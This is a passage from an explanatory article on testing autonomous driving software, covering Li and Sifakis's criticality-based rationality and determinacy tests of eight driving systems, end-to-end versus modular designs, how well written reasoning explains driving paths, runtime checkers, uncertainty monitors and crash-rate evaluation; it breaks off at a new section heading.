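Suppose two tests have the same road layout and the same starting state for the ego vehicle. Test A is at least as hard as test B if every policy that is safe in A is also safe in B. Li's group calls this ranking the criticality order. Rational software that passes A must also pass B, because the policy it used in A would be safe in B too. If it fails B, it did not take a safe option that was available. The term "rational" comes from a principle of the AI pioneer Allen Newell, that an agent takes an action if it knows the action will achieve one of its goals.

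The function pol turns a test into the software's response, so that pol(q₀, s₀, …, sₙ) = q₀, …, qₙ. The software is determinate if restarting the test from any intermediate point i produces the rest of the same manoeuvre, so that pol(qᵢ, sᵢ, …, sₙ) = qᵢ, …, qₙ.

Braking at a constant rate b has this property, because the speed v′ after a distance x depends only on the initial speed v, b and x, through v′² = v² − 2bx. Braking at 5 m/s², a car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. After 17.5 metres it has slowed to 15 m/s and has 22.5 metres to go, the same distance it would need if it had started braking at 15 m/s. More generally, software is determinate if it calculates each next state only from the current state and surroundings.

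Determinism, the subject of the previous section, is a different property from determinacy. Deterministic software that brakes gently for the first second of every stop will repeat each run exactly, but it is not determinate, because restarting it halfway through a stop adds another second of gentle braking. Conversely, determinate software may sometimes go first and sometimes wait in the same situation, as long as it carries out each manoeuvre consistently.

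### The hardest merge that is still fair

Test generators easily create situations in which no driver could avoid a crash. Researchers examined 192 crashes produced by one such tool, AV-Fuzzer, and attributed 151 to the other vehicles. Li's group therefore calculates the hardest test that the ego vehicle could still pass, given how well it accelerates and brakes.

An ego vehicle is about to join a main road from a side road. A car approaching on the main road has priority, and another car is stopped beyond the merge. The ego vehicle can either wait or accelerate and go first. The example below uses values that Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, calculated for Apollo, an open-source modular system.

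| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x_e | Ego vehicle's distance from the point where the routes meet | 40 m |
| v_e | Ego vehicle's speed | 10 m/s |
| vl | Speed limit on the main road | 22.2 m/s (80 km/h) |
| x_a | Arriving car's distance from the meeting point | To be calculated |
| x_f | Distance from the meeting point to the stationary car | To be calculated |
| B(v) | Distance needed to stop from speed v | 17.3 m from 10 m/s, 31.7 m from 15 m/s |
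| TA(x, v) | Time needed to cover distance x, accelerating from speed v | 3.2 s for 40 m from 10 m/s |
| VA(x, v) | Speed reached after accelerating from v over distance x | 15.0 m/s after 40 m from 10 m/s |

Waiting is safe if the ego vehicle can stop before the meeting point, that is, if B(v_e) ≤ x_e. Here it needs 17.3 metres to stop and has 40.

The ego vehicle can safely go first if it meets two conditions. It must reach the meeting point before the arriving car, which in the worst case is driving at the speed limit, so TA(x_e, v_e) ≤ x_a/vl, or x_a ≥ 3.2 × 22.2 ≈ 71 metres. It must then be able to stop behind the stationary car, so B(VA(x_e, v_e)) ≤ x_f. It reaches the meeting point at 15 m/s, so x_f must be at least 31.7 metres.

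The hardest fair test therefore puts the arriving car 71 metres away and the stationary car 31.7 metres beyond the merge. Going first becomes easier if the arriving car is further away or slower, or if the car ahead is further away or moving. Rational software that goes first safely in the hardest test should also do so in these easier ones. Tests with far more room are weak on their own, because a car may pass them by luck without reacting.

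In practice the conditions need some margin, because at exactly 71 metres both cars would reach the meeting point at the same moment. In their merge tests, Li and colleagues also gave the arriving car room to brake behind the ego vehicle, which adds 59.5 metres for Apollo and brings the critical distance to about 131 metres. At a crossing, the ego vehicle must clear the whole junction in time, so the distance in TA includes the junction's length. At traffic lights, it must enter before the amber phase ends. With three seconds of amber, the Apollo vehicle in the example is 0.2 seconds too slow and should stop.

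The ranking also applies only when the ego vehicle merges ahead of the arriving car. If the ego vehicle plans to pull in just behind that car, a more distant car can make the manoeuvre harder, because it may reach the merge at the same time as the ego vehicle.

### Tests of eight driving systems

Li's group applied this analysis to eight open systems in simulation. Apollo, Autoware and the built-in drivers of the Carla and LGSVL simulators are modular. InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive are end-to-end research models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes how these four differ. MILE's network outputs acceleration and steering directly, while the other three produce a path for a conventional controller to follow. LMDrive is built around a large language model that also takes images as input.

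The tests covered merging, changing lanes, crossing a junction with yield signs and crossing one with traffic lights. For each starting speed, the testers varied the distances of the arriving and stationary cars around the critical values. They found four kinds of failure:

- A transition failure is a crash or rule violation near the point where the software switches from waiting to going, often because it overestimates its chance of getting there first.
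- An irrational safety failure is a crash or rule violation in a test that is easier than one the software has passed.
- Irrational overcaution means waiting in an easier test after going first in a harder one.
- An overall failure means that, from a given starting state, the software fails at every combination of distances.

The table shows the share of test cases that ended in each kind of failure. Percentages without a label are transition failures.

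| System | Merge | Lane change | Junction with yield signs | Junction with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8%; overcaution 12.7% | 29.4%; irrational 3.9% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
| Autoware | 18.0% | Overall failure | 61.2% | 16.7% |
| Carla | 9.0% | 17.5%; overall failure from 2 of 4 starts | 47.5% | Overall failure from 2 of 4 starts |
| LGSVL | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | Overall failure |
| InterFuser | 5.1%; irrational 1.7% | 12.5%; irrational 3.8% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
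| MILE | 9.5% | Overall failure | 60.3% | 16.0%; irrational 7.3% |
| Transfuser | 6.8%; irrational 4.2% | Overall failure | 71.5% | Overall failure |
| LMDrive | 2.5%; irrational 4.9% | Overall failure | Overall failure | Overall failure |

Every system had transition failures, and the junction with yield signs was the hardest scenario for most of them. But many of the failures there were not crashes. One rule was that two vehicles must not be in the junction at the same time. When InterFuser started from rest with the other car 5 to 15 metres away, both cars usually ended up in the junction together without touching.

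Five of the eight systems violated rationality. All four end-to-end models had irrational safety failures, at rates between 1.7 and 7.3 per cent in the scenarios affected. Apollo was the only modular system that had them, and the only system that showed irrational overcaution. Li's group concludes that end-to-end systems have many more irrational safety failures than modular ones.

That comparison is uneven because the modular systems received the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator, while the end-to-end models had to work from simulated sensor data. Some of the end-to-end failures may therefore be perception errors that the modular systems could not have made. Systems that failed overall also had little chance to show irrationality. Autoware, for example, never changed lanes, so it could not pass a hard lane change and then fail an easier one.

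The groups also differed in how often the testers ran each case. Carla can produce different sensor data for the same situation, so Li and colleagues ran every end-to-end test five times. They point out five merges in which InterFuser crashed although it had managed harder ones. Each crash occurred in only one of five runs, so a single run would have had about an 80 per cent chance of missing it. In another merge, five runs produced four different outcomes. These failures probably reflect run-to-run variation as much as a consistent preference for the wrong manoeuvre.

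The modular systems, by contrast, ran deterministically. Li and colleagues switched off multithreading in Apollo, made Autoware's components run in a strict order and fixed the random settings of the other two. Apollo's failures therefore show that software can run the same way every time and still treat similar situations inconsistently.

The arriving car also complicates the results, because it ran the same software as the ego vehicle and reacted to it. When Apollo approached the merge at 15 m/s, it went first if the arriving car started 65 to 80 metres away, but waited if that car started 90 to 150 metres away. This happened because the arriving car had time to move sideways within its lane and pass first when it started further back, but when it started closer, it didn't have time and stopped to let the ego vehicle in. Most of Apollo's 12.7 per cent overcaution seems to come from this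 pattern, so the figure is weak evidence of how Apollo decides in a fixed situation. Similarly, in the five InterFuser crashes, the arriving car ran into the ego vehicle after the ego vehicle had merged and stopped.

Li's group also compared tests that should be equally hard. Some systems passed a test but failed it after the testers rotated the vehicles' positions on the map, leaving all distances and speeds the same. LMDrive merged successfully in front of a car 35 metres from the merge. When the testers added a second car behind the first, 45 metres away, LMDrive waited for both to pass.

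They argue that the second car should make no difference, because a vehicle that can safely merge in front of the first car is also clear of the second. One could defend LMDrive's caution by noting that the second car would have little room if the first braked, but it is unclear whether LMDrive waited for any such reason. Either way, a tester who had seen only the first merge would have predicted the second one wrongly.

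The end-to-end models also had low top speeds, from 14 to 23 km/h, which could hide faults that appear only at higher speeds. Li and colleagues compared the safety of the two groups and found similar overall failure rates.

### Restarting a manoeuvre halfway

The determinacy results were worse. None of the eight systems was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL was when braking.

Apollo needs 50.0 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Once it has slowed to 15 m/s, it needs only another 20.4 metres, but if it starts braking at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 metres. The gap grows at higher speeds. Li's group compared a car that has slowed from 30 to 27.5 m/s with one that starts braking at 27.5 m/s. The second needs 26.0 metres more to stop with Apollo and 22.1 metres more with Autoware.

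A test of Carla's driver shows how inconsistent decisions can lead to a crash. The car started 11.05 metres from a junction at 5.0 m/s, with another car arriving from 27.6 metres away. It accelerated, crossed ahead of the other car and stopped in time behind a stationary one. 2.7 metres into this manoeuvre, it was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the arriving car was 20.75 metres away. When the testers started a new run from exactly those values, the car accelerated less and collided with the arriving car in the junction.

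These results depend on what counts as the state. Two cars with the same position and speed can be in different physical conditions. A car that has slowed from 30 to 27.5 m/s is already braking hard, while one that starts the test at 27.5 m/s is not braking. Li and colleagues say the gaps arise because the braking rate depends on how long the car has been braking.

The omitted braking state probably explains most of Apollo's gap. Under Apollo's settings, braking builds up by 4 m/s² per second to a maximum of 6 m/s², so it takes 1.5 seconds to reach full strength, and it eases off by 2 m/s² per second at the end. A simple model with these limits reproduces Apollo's stopping distances from 15 and 20 m/s. For the comparison at 27.5 m/s, it gives a gap of about 19 metres, roughly 70 per cent of the reported 26 metres. A car at that speed travels the full 26 metres in only 0.95 seconds.

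Li's group allows a state to include "any other relevant attributes". If the current braking rate were one of them, Apollo would look much closer to determinate. Something similar may be true of Carla's driver, since the restarted car had not yet begun to accelerate, but the group does not report a restart that also restored the acceleration.

A planner's hidden state can also include its earlier decisions. Many human drivers, once they have decided to go, keep going unless something changes. Software with a similar rule avoids hesitating in the middle of a junction, but it will respond differently if a test starts there, because it has no earlier decision in memory. Removing this memory to make the software determinate could make it drive worse.

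Testers can still be misled if they count a speed of 27.5 m/s as covered by a stop from 30 m/s. A car that first sees an obstacle at 27.5 m/s will need up to 26 metres more to stop than they expect. Treating the braking rate as part of the state would prevent this mistake, but it gives the tester another variable to cover and control.

### How many tests this would save

The merge has four variables: the ego vehicle's distance and speed, and the distances of the other two cars. With 20 values for each, there are 160,000 combinations.

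With rationality, the tester runs only the hardest fair test for each distance and speed of the ego vehicle, which removes most of the tests and leaves 400. With determinacy, the tester can start every manoeuvre from the greatest distance at which it would begin, because the vehicle passes through the shorter distances along the way. That leaves 20 tests, one for each starting speed. In practice, the tester would run a small cluster of tests around each critical value, because estimates of a car's acceleration and braking are never exact.

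Monotonic acceleration and braking reduce the number of starting speeds that need testing. Monotonic here means that a car that starts faster needs more distance to stop, covers a given distance sooner and reaches a higher speed when it accelerates. Testers can therefore check the lowest and highest speeds in a range and infer what happens in between.

For Apollo at 40 metres from the merge, consider starting speeds between 5 and 10 m/s. A start at 5 m/s takes the longest, 4.6 seconds, so the arriving car must be at least 102 metres away. A start at 10 m/s leads to the highest speed at the merge, 15 m/s, so the stationary car must be at least 31.7 metres beyond it. Any start in between is feasible with these distances. The saving costs some coverage. From 10 m/s, going first is already possible when the arriving car is 80 metres away, but this range of speeds does not cover that case. Narrower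 ranges cover more and need more tests. (These figures again leave out the braking margin for the arriving car.)

Of the three properties, monotonicity is the easiest to accept, and Apollo's calculated values satisfy it. Rationality is harder to establish, because a tester can skip the easier tests only if the software is rational, but the direct way to check this is to run those tests. A sample of them can reveal irrationality, as it did for five systems, but cannot rule it out. In InterFuser's merges, irrational failures made up only 1.7 per cent of cases, so a sample of 40 cases would include none of them about half the time. To get the full saving in testing, engineers need to argue from the software's design that it is rational and use tests to check that argument.

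Hard tests cannot replace ordinary driving either. Li and colleagues compared their results with the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark made up of longer routes. The Leaderboard recorded no merging crashes for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive, whereas the critical tests produced merging crashes with all four end-to-end models. But on the Leaderboard, cars drove through lights that had been red for some time. LMDrive did this or otherwise broke traffic-light rules 2.89 times per kilometre on one set of routes. The critical tests did not detect the problem because they focused on the moment a light turns amber and the car has to either stop or go.

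### Comparing linked tests

Software testers can check consistency between similar cases with metamorphic testing. They run a test, change it in a way that should have a known effect on the result, run it again, and compare the two results. For example, changing a parked car's color from blue to green should not change how the ego vehicle drives past it. The rule that links the two tests is called a metamorphic relation.

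Consistency is an attractive requirement because testers can check it without a complete test oracle. They do not have to specify the ideal speed for passing a parked car to notice that the vehicle slows down only for green ones. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) cites an early example, DeepRoad, which changed the environmental conditions in a scene and looked for inconsistent driving.

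Rationality is a one-way relation of this kind. It requires a vehicle that passes the harder of two tests to pass the easier one too, but not to drive identically in both. The merge with the added second car is a more conventional metamorphic test, and LMDrive's change of behaviour is a recent example of what such tests can find.

Human experts have had to write most metamorphic relations and choose recordings that fit them. *AutoMT* (2025) automates both steps. It uses large language models to extract relations from traffic rules, such as that a vehicle should slow down in a school zone. It then selects suitable original cases, since a motorway recording would be no use for testing the school-zone rule. It can then generate the second case from real driving data.

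The relations can be wrong. If a tester adds fog to a scene and expects the same speed, a car that sensibly slows down will fail the test. A model can also be consistently bad. If it ignores a pedestrian in both sunshine and rain, the two results agree, so comparing them won't detect the failure. Random variation between runs can also look like inconsistency. With software as variable as InterFuser was in some merges, a tester needs several runs of each case before attributing a difference to the change in the scene. Repeatable execution would reduce the number of runs that metamorphic tests need.

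Knowing which tests are equivalent also prevents double counting. A tool called DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios for driving software, 52 of which ended in accidents. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, only four of the 52 were distinct. The others differed only in objects that should not have mattered to the ego vehicle.

### Designing for consistency

Li's group concludes that developers should design driving software to be rational and determinate from the start. Otherwise, they think it is impossible to show the reliability they consider necessary, about one failure in 100 million hours of operation.

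The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that testers cannot assume rationality or determinacy, even for deterministic modular software. It comes from one group's simulation tests of eight open systems, some of which could not change lanes at all. Nobody has published a comparable test of the software in a commercial robotaxi.

The scenarios are also much simpler than most city driving. Each contains one conflict with one arriving car, plus a stationary car ahead, and everyone is supposed to obey the traffic rules. Li and colleagues defend this simplicity by arguing that a journey is a series of such situations, so a vehicle that handles each one safely will complete the journey safely. This is plausible for merges and junctions with clear priority, but harder to apply to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, or to a cyclist and an oncoming car that both limit where the ego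 vehicle can go. With several road users, one test may be harder than another in some respects and easier in others, and the criticality order then does not rank the two.

To build such software, Sifakis and Harel recommend a hybrid design, in which learned components handle tasks such as perception while decisions follow an explicit model. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, again favours modular designs and sees growing interest in moving away from end-to-end ones. An explicit planner gives engineers rules they can check for consistency, but the modular systems in these tests had explicit planners too, and none of them was determinate when accelerating. Li's group believes that developers could in theory guarantee rationality through a traditional design process, but finds it difficult to imagine how they could do so for an end-to-end model.

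## The case for driving models learned end to end

Tesla used to build its driving software from separate modules because they were much easier to debug. It gave up that advantage because its engineers found it so hard to write human values down as code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, gives this account in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

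Wayve, a London company, took the same approach earlier. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the company has argued since 2017 for replacing the hand-engineered modules with one neural network. Elon Musk wasn't convinced when he first heard the idea, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia now publishes end-to-end research models, and even Waymo, which runs the best-known robotaxi service, trains its software end to end. These developers argue that the messages and rules that make modular software testable also limit how well it can drive.

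### What rules and messages leave out

Elluswamy set out Tesla's reasons in an October 2025 post, translated in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). In one example, a large puddle covers the car's lane, and the only way around it is through the oncoming lane. Driving there is normally a bad idea, but the view is clear and nobody is coming. A programmer would have to decide in advance how much water justifies the detour and how far ahead the road must be empty, whereas a network can learn the trade-off from human drivers.

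A chicken beside the road may want to cross it, while a goose may be content to stay there. As with the cyclist's glance over the shoulder, perception can pass this information to the planner only if the message between them has a field for it, and engineers cannot foresee every field they will need.

In an end-to-end model, training determines which details of the camera images to keep. It compares the model's path with the one a human driver took, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the difference, and adjusts them all, including those that process the images. The early layers therefore learn to preserve the details that the later layers use to choose a path.

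The third argument is about scale. According to Elluswamy, Tesla's fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, from which the company selects unusual cases for training. In one video, the car slows on a wet road because the vehicle ahead may skid, hit the barrier and bounce back, although nobody wrote a rule for this. But the video is a hand-picked success. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) offers firmer evidence, though about model size rather than data. It reports that planning improved consistently as the model grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Nvidia also admits that end-to-end models remain brittle in rare, dangerous situations, where they have few examples to learn from.

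Elluswamy acknowledges that it is hard for Tesla's model to reduce about 2 billion pieces of input, mostly small patches of recent camera images, to a steering and an acceleration command without relying on coincidences in the data. Koopman's problem of the orange safety shirts is the same difficulty on a far smaller scale.

Elluswamy argues that end-to-end models have predictable timing. A network that performs the same operations on every frame takes about the same time for each. Models that write out their reasoning first lose some of this advantage, though, because longer text takes more time to generate.

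### Where the developers differ

Waymo accepts much of this argument. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company recommends fewer, larger models and wants data to replace "brittle human priors". But it rejects pure end-to-end designs, which map pixels straight to steering, because it is hard to understand how they reach decisions.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise in which one part of the model combines the sensor data and outputs a list of objects along with learned internal values. A slower vision-language model, which processes images and text, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate paths. The system is end-to-end in the sense that training adjusts all the parts together, but engineers can still compare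 the object list with what was really there.

Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice-president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. The article gives no test results to support this claim, and notes that the standards Waymo promotes also favour Waymo because of its head start. Tesla and Wayve are pursuing simpler designs, which they expect to prevail as data and computing power grow. But Wayve's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and little is known about it. Understanding AI suspects that both sides exaggerate their differences.

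### What testers lose

An engineer can test a modular planner by giving it an invented cyclist directly as input. An end-to-end model is less controllable, because the engineer has to produce images from every camera that show the cyclist and stay consistent with one another over several seconds. Developers increasingly use learned simulators for this. The model is also less observable. If the car brakes late, the engineer can't tell from the test whether the network missed the cyclist or misjudged the danger.

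The effects of a repair are also harder to contain in an end-to-end model. If engineers retrain the network on a thousand clips of cyclists, the parameters that change also affect how the car merges and stops at lights, so any earlier test result may no longer hold. Changing a modular planner can have side effects too, but it doesn't change perception, so the old perception test results remain valid.

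Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, provide some evidence of such side effects. They asked models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if something changed. Four driving models were built on the same language models as general-purpose models in the study, and all four scored lower than their counterparts, by 2 to 34 percentage points. Two driving models built on the same base differed by 9 points, which the team attributes to the rewards used in training. The questions test understanding, not driving, and the scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong. The model with the largest drop got 37 per cent right, when guessing would give about 46, so part of its drop may be due to the format of its answers.

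### What practitioners asked for

Testing end-to-end systems was also the main concern in *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, May 2026), a study with 21 practitioners at a long-established automotive company. Four of them proposed 12 questions, and a group of five rated each for importance and urgency on a five-point scale.

| Question | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| How does the choice of end-to-end or modular design affect testing? | 4.4 |
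| How can one argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete? | 4.4 |
| How can one show that a simulator is credible? | 4.2 |
| How should unit testing and other conventional methods change for end-to-end systems? | 4.0 |
| How can safety evidence be reused after retraining and updates? | 3.8 |
| How can one test the quality of the data? | 3.6 |
| How can one argue that testing of any ADS is complete? | 3.4 |
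| How can one define scenario tests systematically? | 3.4 |
| How should one handle an infinite number of possible scenarios? | 3.2 |
| Which coverage measures are usable? | 3.2 |
| How can tests cover the ODD and rare events? | 2.8 |
| Which measures define "enough" testing in traffic with several road users? | 2.8 |

The researchers then looked for work on the two top questions and selected 17 papers from 1,389. Sixteen describe ways to generate difficult scenarios. Eight of these search through possible situations, four use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), two use generative image models and two add misleading patterns to what the cameras see. Only one paper deals with completeness. Its method learns how real scenarios vary and generates plausible variations, but practitioners still did not know what level of coverage to aim for or how to measure it.

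They considered most of the approaches relevant and already used something similar to a few of them. They rated the hardest fair tests of Li, Sifakis and colleagues highly valuable, because differences in performance show up most clearly near the limits of safety. CoCoMagic fitted their need to check updates, since it compares two versions of the software in linked scenarios and looks for behaviour that has got worse. They were also interested in a misleading pattern printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt, because they had seen perception miss people due to the colour of their clothing.

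Other methods seemed less feasible. Practitioners doubted that a real camera would record some of the pixel-level changes, and found the scenarios from two reinforcement-learning tools hard to interpret or unrealistic. A tool that generates video for several cameras looked promising but would take a lot of work to integrate. Many of the company's scenarios are recorded drives that engineers cannot freely modify, which rules out some search methods for now.

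These are first impressions from a workshop at one company, not trial results. The practitioners wanted to know what should replace unit tests, but the papers mostly described more ways to trigger failures in the whole car. To find out why the car failed, engineers need information from inside the model or from the software around it.

### Reading objects and maps out of the network

One remedy is to train the network to describe the car's surroundings as well as plan its path. Developers attach an extra output layer, called a decoder, and train it to identify objects or lanes, or reconstruct a 3D scene, from the network's internal values. Tesla's model can reconstruct a scene in 3D from the car's ordinary cameras in about 220 milliseconds. Elluswamy says that because of such outputs, debugging an end-to-end model is not a major problem in practice.

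Decoded scenes restore some of the observability that testers lose without a separate perception module. An engineer can measure how often the decoded objects match the real ones, much as with such a module, and can trace a pedestrian through the frames before a late stop. If the pedestrian is missing from the decoded scene, the network may not have detected them, but the decoder may also be at fault.

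The path may still depend on other internal values. Waymo's design reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because its decoder receives learned values as well as the object list. To find out whether the pedestrian affected the path, an engineer has to change the input, for example by erasing the pedestrian from the images, and see whether the path changes.

### Written reasoning

Some developers have the model generate explanations of its driving in words. Wayve's Lingo-1 could answer questions about the car's driving (Fortune, 2023). Newer models generate their reasoning before the car's path. Nvidia's Alpamayo models generate one sentence linking a decision to its cause, such as nudging right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane. A separate decoder then generates the path.

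Training with such sentences seems to improve driving. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that its model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produces only paths, and that the car left the road 35 per cent less often in simulation. Reinforcement learning also made the model's sentences and paths 37 per cent more consistent, though this does not show that the sentences caused the paths.

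These models first generate written reasoning from the images and other inputs, then generate a path from both the reasoning and the same inputs. The path can therefore ignore the reasoning. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that in Alpamayo, the path decoder has access to everything the language model stored while it processed the images and text, not only the finished sentence. Some other designs don't use the text to generate the path at all, according to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

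Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested how much the reasoning text affects the path in four models. They kept the images fixed, edited the model's reasoning and measured how far the path moved on average. Some edits changed the decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and others deleted the text. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to exclude sensitivity to wording alone. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

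In a separate check without edits, they compared the direction stated in the text with the side on which the path ended. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras, calculated from the team's averages.

| Model and dataset | Largest effect of a changed meaning | Effect of deleting the text | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 |
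| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 4% | 7% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, but changing the text's content affects the path less than removing the text does. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, false reasoning moves the path more than in any other model, but deleting the reasoning barely changes it. This suggests that the model usually gets the information it needs from the images and that the reasoning adds little.

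The low percentages don't necessarily indicate bad driving. If the images show a truck on the left, a good driver should disregard a sentence that puts it on the right. Blanking the cameras is also a drastic change to compare against, since moving over within a lane may shift a path by only a metre. The poor match between stated and actual direction in the Alpamayo models may also have a harmless cause, because a car that nudges left on a road that curves right can still end up to the right of where it started. Even so, the text fails as an explanation, because an engineer couldn't infer from it what produced the path.

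Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to erase the object named in the reasoning. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, so it did depend on the images. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new reasoning. They give examples of this mismatch but do not report how often it occurred.

Other studies support the same conclusion. When Chembu and colleagues gave models contradictory explanations for a single scene, Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. Across 13 models, accuracy on causal questions had almost no correlation with path accuracy (r = −0.1), though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate link. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), the general-purpose model GPT-4o described a scene correctly but planned a path based on false information supplied as text.

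### A separate checker

A developer can also leave the network opaque and check its output. Waymo has a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. In 2016, Koopman and Wagner recommended a similar approach, pairing complex algorithms with simpler monitors. Waymo's layer is only partly rule-based; the company describes it as an AI system that also uses reinforcement learning.

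A simple checker is much easier to test than the network. An engineer can give it an invented pedestrian and a path that passes too close, knowing that it should reject the path. The checker also records which path it rejected, when and under which rule, but not why the network proposed that path.

The checker also needs the positions of objects around the vehicle. If it relies on objects decoded from the driving network and the network misses a pedestrian, the checker will miss the pedestrian too. Waymo says its model's object list supports safety checks while the vehicle is driving, but does not say how much the validation layer depends on it.

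Designers must also choose how far ahead the checker looks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a checker that rejects actions that would later prevent the vehicle from completing its task. It reacted too late when it looked one or two steps ahead. Its false-rejection rate in fault-free driving was 8 per cent at the paper's preferred setting of four steps and 2 per cent at eight. However, the success rates are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests about six runs per setting, too few to rank the settings. False rejections can be dangerous because a car that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind.

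### Predicting failure while driving

Another kind of monitor tries to estimate when the network's output is unreliable. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, trained several copies of a network that keeps a car on the track, each from different random initial weights. If the N copies give steering angles y₁, …, y_N for the same image, the command is their mean μ, and the uncertainty is their variance, (1/N) Σ(yₙ − μ)². The copies tend to give similar angles for familiar images, but their angles may diverge in snow or at night because the training data didn't constrain them in those conditions. The monitor raises an alarm when the variance exceeds a threshold set during normal, sunny driving.

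The monitor was tested on 265 simulated failures caused by bad weather, darkness or deliberately damaged networks. With five copies, it detected all the failures one second ahead, and 81 per cent of its alarms were correct. Three seconds ahead, it detected 84 per cent of the failures, and 71 per cent of its alarms were correct. With 50 copies, the detection rates were the same, but the share of correct alarms rose to 100 per cent at one second and 89 per cent at three. Five copies took only 2.5 milliseconds per image. At 30 miles an hour, the simulated car travels about 40 metres in three seconds.

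These figures are impressive, but they come from an easy problem, in which a small network followed a closed track with no other traffic and failures were common. Failures are rare on real roads, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. If a monitor checks every three seconds and gives a false alarm once in a thousand checks, it will give more than one an hour. If the car fails once in a thousand hours, there will be about 1,200 false alarms for every real failure.

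Newer results on real driving data are much weaker. *BATON* (2026) tested whether models could predict when control would pass between a human driver and the automation. At one false alarm an hour, they predicted 0 to 28 per cent of handovers, depending on the task and the model. Where they predicted any, the median warning was two to three seconds, and the test allowed at most three. Handovers are harder to predict than crashes in one respect, because drivers may take over for reasons unrelated to danger. For comparison, the robot-arm monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) gave an early alarm in 48 per cent of failing attempts in one set of simulated tasks, with early false alarms in 7.3 per cent.

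Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether monitors that predict planning failures need access to the network's internal values. They studied VAD, an end-to-end planner, on recorded drives, and counted a frame as a failure if the planned path averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds. They scored each monitor by the probability that it rated a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. A monitor that used the network's internal values scored 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path scored 0.924. Adding the internal values to the second monitor did not improve its score.

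When the definition of failure also included new collisions, 31 per cent of frames counted as failures. Setting aside the riskiest fifth of frames reduced the failure rate to 17 per cent. From these figures, the external monitor caught about 57 per cent of the failures, and about 89 per cent of its alarms were correct. But many of these "failures" were just choices that differed from the human's. For plans that came within a metre of another road user, both monitors scored only about 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5. VAD never controlled the car, so the study could not measure how much warning the monitor would give before a real crash.

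### The missed pedestrian again

Suppose an end-to-end model was driving the car that braked late for the pedestrian behind the van. Decoded objects would help the engineer most, because they show roughly when the network detected the pedestrian and can be checked against the recording. A checker's log would also show whether the network had proposed a dangerous path and when the checker stepped in. Both improve observability, but they don't explain why the network produced the path it did.

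With an uncertainty alarm, the engineer would know which seconds to examine, but little about the cause. Advani and colleagues' external monitor performed just as well without any information from inside the network, so a good warning does not mean that anyone can see what the network is doing.

An explanation such as "slowing for the pedestrian" would help the engineer least. In the models tested so far, such explanations are plausible but may have little to do with how the model made its decision. The engineer would learn more by erasing the pedestrian from the recording and rerunning the model.

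## The case for judging vehicles by their driving record

Insurers set premiums for human drivers by looking at their claims, without knowing how those drivers make decisions. Some safety researchers would judge automated vehicles similarly, by counting crashes per mile and comparing that rate with the rate for human drivers on the same roads. On this view, vehicles that crash less are safer, even if no engineer can explain why a network chose a particular path. Eric Teoh directs statistical services at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. He accepts that there are many ways to measure safety, but calls crash rates "a really important one" in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

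Few people would judge a vehicle by its driving record alone. Waymo, which publishes the most data, uses its crash figures as a check after deployment and approves each software release based on other evidence, including a safety case.

A driving record covers the sensors, software, brakes and remote staff together, in real traffic. It doesn't depend on the accuracy of a simulator, and almost everyone accepts a crash as a test oracle. The main drawback is that serious crashes are rare, so it takes a great many miles to learn anything from their absence.

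### How many miles are enough

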